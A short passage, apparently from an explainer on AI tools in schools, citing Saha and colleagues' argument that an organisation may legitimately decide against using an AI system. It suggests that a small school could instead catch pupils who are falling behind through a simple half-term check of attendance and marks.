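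If nobody can do these checks, the school shouldn't use the tool. Saha and colleagues argue that deciding against a system should count as a legitimate safety measure, and that organisations should consider alternatives that don't involve AI. A school with 90 pupils may lose little by going without the tool, since the teachers know every child, though they can still overlook a quiet pupil who attends every day and is slowly falling behind. To catch this, the head teacher could check every pupil's attendance and marks each half-term using a short written rule, which should take an afternoon.
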